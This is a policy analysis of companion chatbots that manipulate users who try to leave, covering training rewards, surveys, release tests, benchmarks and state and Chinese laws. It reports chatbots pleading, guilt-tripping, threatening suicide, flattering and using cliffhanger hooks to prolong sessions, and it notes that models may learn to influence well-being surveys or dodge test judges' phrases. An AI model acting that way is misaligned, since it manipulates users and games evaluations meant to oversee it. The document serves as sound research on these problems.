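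This would remove little data, because most conversations contain no goodbye. Its main weakness is that it wouldn't change how those conversations are scored, so the chatbot's last message would still count as a failure. The chatbot could also start clinging earlier. If the user writes "it's getting late", a detector that looks for parting phrases may miss it, and the model can still earn a reward for replying with a cliffhanger.

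### Asking users later

None of these changes shows a company whether a user was glad to have stayed. The company could ask the next day, "Did you chat for longer than you wanted to?" The answers could distinguish users who stayed up for a good story from those who stayed because the companion begged them to. The company could also use a longer survey to ask about loneliness, sleep or time with friends.

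Such answers would be scarce. If an app asks the question after 1% of sessions and one user in ten responds, it gets 1,000 answers per million sessions. Meta gets about as many hearts from a million messages, and hearts have the advantage of applying to particular replies. Han and colleagues mention trust and retention only as signals to explore in future work.

Regret would be easier to use in an A/B test, where nobody has to work out which reply caused it. If 20% of users regret their sessions with the old version, about 6,500 answers for each version would usually be enough to detect a rise to 22%. A large app could collect these in days. Well-being surveys take longer, because loneliness changes slowly and for many reasons unrelated to the app.

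People who have deleted the app probably won't answer a survey, and those who have come to depend on it may not regret using it. Similarly, Claude's users gave an above-average share of thumbs-up in conversations where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. If a company trained a chatbot on the survey answers, the chatbot could also learn to influence them, for example by telling users every evening how much good these talks are doing them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used well-being surveys to study ChatGPT's users, but no company appears to have published results from training a companion chatbot on regret or well-being.

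### Letting behavior block a release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

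Under the new policy, the tone team's feeling that something was off about HH could have been enough to stop it. But the policy works only if the company is willing to act on such a feeling. OpenAI set no threshold for doing so, and the people who weigh the testers' doubts against a promising A/B test work for the company that benefits from the release. Testers will also sometimes be wrong and hold back a model that would have been better for users.

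OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers may notice things that employees miss. But the people most eager to test a new ChatGPT are unlikely to be typical users, and some may love the warmth that worries the tone team.

### Benchmarks for flattery and attachment

A benchmark can make such doubts easier to defend because it scores every model's replies to the same prompts. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative design, including sycophancy and "user retention". The retention prompts invite the chatbot into a friendship, and other language models judge whether it responds as a friend in a way that could mislead the user. A high score therefore means that the chatbot presents itself as a friend. A companion app does this by definition, so the score is little help in predicting whether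 it will let the user leave.

INTIMA, a benchmark that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published the same year, deals more directly with companionship. They based its 368 prompts on Reddit posts by people who had formed relationships with chatbots. The benchmark sorts replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. All four general-purpose models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

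Both benchmarks send a single message and score a single reply, so neither reproduces the situation in the farewell audit, where a chatbot has been talking with someone who then wants to leave. The newer tests from 2026 don't reproduce it either, since Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy and CogManip includes no goodbyes.

A company could add goodbyes to its release test fairly cheaply. If testers say goodbye 300 times and the chatbot never gives a manipulative reply, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The wellness app Flourish came close to this standard, with no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. The company should spread the goodbyes across popular characters, including possessive ones, and include some users with months of stored memories, because an average over mild characters and new users could hide the worst cases.

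It is hard to decide what counts as a failure. Judges will agree that "You're not going" is one, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" could introduce a kind word or a trick. If engineers train against the test, the model will probably stop using the phrases that judges recognize as failures and keep using those they don't. It would also help to measure whether real users who say goodbye take longer to leave with the new version than with the old one. A longer delay would count against the new version, whereas an ordinary A/B test would count it as a success.

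### What US states have enacted

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, lost its rule on engagement before the governor signed it on October 13, 2025. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to *SB 243*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. For users they know to be minors, companies must also show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the law as more limited and more focused on disclosure than the laws that Oregon and Washington passed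 a few months later.

Oregon and Washington addressed how chatbots respond when minors try to leave. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies when a minor wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete an account. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar clause in its list of "manipulative engagement techniques". The list also includes "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" and prompting a minor to come back for companionship.

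New York already required a reminder every three hours for users of any age. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors. These features, listed in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), include outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", emotional appeals, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps.

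California addressed the subject again in SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks", encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Unless a parent changes the settings, a child is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications.

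| Law | Whom it protects | What it has on engagement or leaving | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Everyone in part, known minors in full | Break reminders every three hours | 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Users the company has reason to believe are minors | No guilt or simulated distress when the user wants to leave | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | The same, and no prompting to return for companionship | January 1, 2027 |
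| New York S. 9051-B | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No flattery, emotional appeals or claimed relationship | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't determined | Time limits, and no discouraging of breaks | July 1, 2027 |

As of December 2026, Oregon and Washington have rules against guilt-tripping a minor who says goodbye, but neither state's rules are in force yet. California also appears to have a gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the break reminders. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but SB 1119's own protections for minors start six months later.

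By mid-2026, twelve other states had enacted rules for companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's governor had vetoed a bill. Some states apply their restrictions to all users so that companies don't have to check ages.

### Which farewells the laws would stop

Oregon's clause fits the plea of neediness almost perfectly, because "Please don't leave, I need you!" simulates distress and asks for sympathy. It is less certain that the clause covers restraint, because a character who grabs the user's arm expresses control and perhaps no distress. The curiosity hook is probably legal, because "I took a selfie today. Do you want to see it?" involves no loneliness, guilt or abandonment. Yet in the experiments, this kind of reply kept people in the conversation longest.

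Washington's list gives only examples of manipulative techniques, so a court could decide that a hook also counts if it prolongs "an emotional relationship with the user". In California, a prosecutor could argue that a hook discourages a child from taking a break. It is hard to predict whether either argument would succeed against a chatbot that merely offered to tell the user one more thing.

Washington's law also covers some replies that let the user leave. If a chatbot told a 15-year-old to enjoy the day and check in that evening, as ChatGPT told the student in Chen and Hiniker's study, this could count as prompting a minor to return for companionship. The legislature's choice is defensible, because an invitation to come back every evening may build a stronger habit than a plea to stay for five minutes. But it means the law restricts encouraging attachment as well as obstructing an exit.

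California's time limits, by contrast, apply whatever the chatbot writes. They would end the longest sessions, but a reward for conversation length could still train a chatbot to prolong shorter ones. Half of the conversations on Chai in 2022 had ten messages or fewer, and extending one from ten messages to twelve wouldn't bring the user near the one-hour limit.

### Rules about replies and rules about training

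Nearly all of these provisions concern what the chatbot tells a minor. None of the five laws prohibits companies from training chatbots on conversation length or retention, or from choosing which version to release based on how many users it brought back.

New York's law comes closest in its wording, banning outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that supersede the chatbot's safety guardrails. But a company can comply by keeping its guardrails and training for engagement within them. A chatbot that tries to keep a user talking after "good night" would violate this ban only if the company had a guardrail for goodbyes. Oregon's law bans "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to maximize a minor's time with the chatbot. This refers to rewards that the user receives, such as in-app currency for logging in every day, not to the reward signals used in training.

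The June 2026 version of SB 1119 might have gone further than the final one. It defined a "sycophantic" reply as one that validated the user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An investigator applying that definition would have had good reason to ask what the company rewarded and what its A/B tests had found. The final wording is about praise out of proportion to the context, which a judge can assess from the conversation alone.

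This makes the law easier to enforce but reveals less to outsiders about training. Some of the remaining provisions could still expose training records. Washington's law covers praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, and a document showing that engineers rewarded conversation length would be useful evidence of that design. From July 2027, California will also require companies to document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must cover the chatbot's design, configuration and operation, so it could reasonably include the reward.

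Independent auditors are to check companies' compliance by 2029, but until 2032 the audits apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Character.AI, with revenue of a little over $5 million a month, would be far below that threshold. The audits will therefore cover the largest general assistants but may miss most companion apps.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in a draft published for comment in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It would also require services that offer emotional companionship to give adults as well as children an easy way to exit, and to stop when they ask to leave. The ban on design goals comes closer to regulating the training target than anything in the five state laws, but a company can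 easily evade it on paper by calling its goal "satisfaction" and measuring that by how long people stay.

A ban on certain replies is easier to check than a ban on certain rewards, because anyone can test a chatbot by saying good night to it, while only the company and perhaps an auditor can see the reward. It also covers clinging from every cause, including imitation of novels and user-written characters. But it leaves the incentive in place, so a company that bans pleading while rewarding longer conversations in training should expect more hooks to keep users talking.

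### Who enforces the rules

In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. This is the only remedy in the five laws that could undo training, but it would not apply to a model trained on lawfully collected conversations, whatever reward the company used.

Oregon lets people who have suffered a loss or injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. A teenager who goes to bed twenty minutes late because of a chatbot's cliffhanger does not meet that standard, so only prosecutors could enforce the law against the mildest and most effective tactics.

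At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission's orders to seven companies could produce the most information about rewards, but the Commission issued them as part of a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Existing consumer law could also protect adults. In a letter to several AI developers, quoted in the California committee's analysis of SB 1119, 42 state attorneys general described sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns" and gave "manipulating users to increase retention" as an example. This is their opinion, and no court has tested it yet.

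### Vague terms and adults' choices

The objection that these laws are vague is strongest for New York's, which doesn't define "flattery". A chatbot that tells a child "Great question!" has arguably broken the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, argued that the bill would effectively keep minors from using increasingly essential tools. A cautious company may well decide that excluding minors is cheaper than going to court over what counts as flattery.

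Precise rules have the opposite problem, because companies can see how to get around them. Oregon's clause on goodbyes is an example. California's test of proportion is a compromise. Most people can tell that "brilliant" is too much praise for a spelling test with six mistakes, but the rule will be harder to apply to a companion that calls a lonely teenager "the most interesting person I know", because nobody can say how much affection from a chatbot is right.

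Businesses also worried that rules for children would spread to adults. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) complained that an earlier draft of the bill gave companies some duties toward "users" without saying whether this meant only minors. The final law is clearer, but an operator that doesn't determine a user's age must still give that user the protections meant for children. An adult who refuses an age check may therefore get a companion that doesn't remember the previous day's conversation and stops after an hour.

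The state rules on flattery and goodbyes described above don't apply to users known to be adults. This leaves out many of the people in the evidence, including the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed. Adults are entitled to choose an affectionate companion, or a jealous one for a story, and many GPT-4o users were angry when OpenAI gave them a less warm model. But choosing a character is different from agreeing to what it does when the user tries to leave. The woman whose companion threatened suicide wanted to end the relationship, not play out that scene.

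A narrow rule for adults could respect both wishes. The companion could be as loving as the user liked, but once the user said goodbye, it would have to let them leave unless they had explicitly asked for a character who doesn't. It could say "I'll miss you. Sleep well" but not "Don't go." The rule would cover only replies to a goodbye, which are a small share of what a companion says. Companies would still have to keep the clingy setting from becoming the default in practice, for instance by recommending possessive characters because they are popular. Some users would switch it on and later regret it, so switching it off should be at least as easy, preferably without having to discuss it with the companion first.
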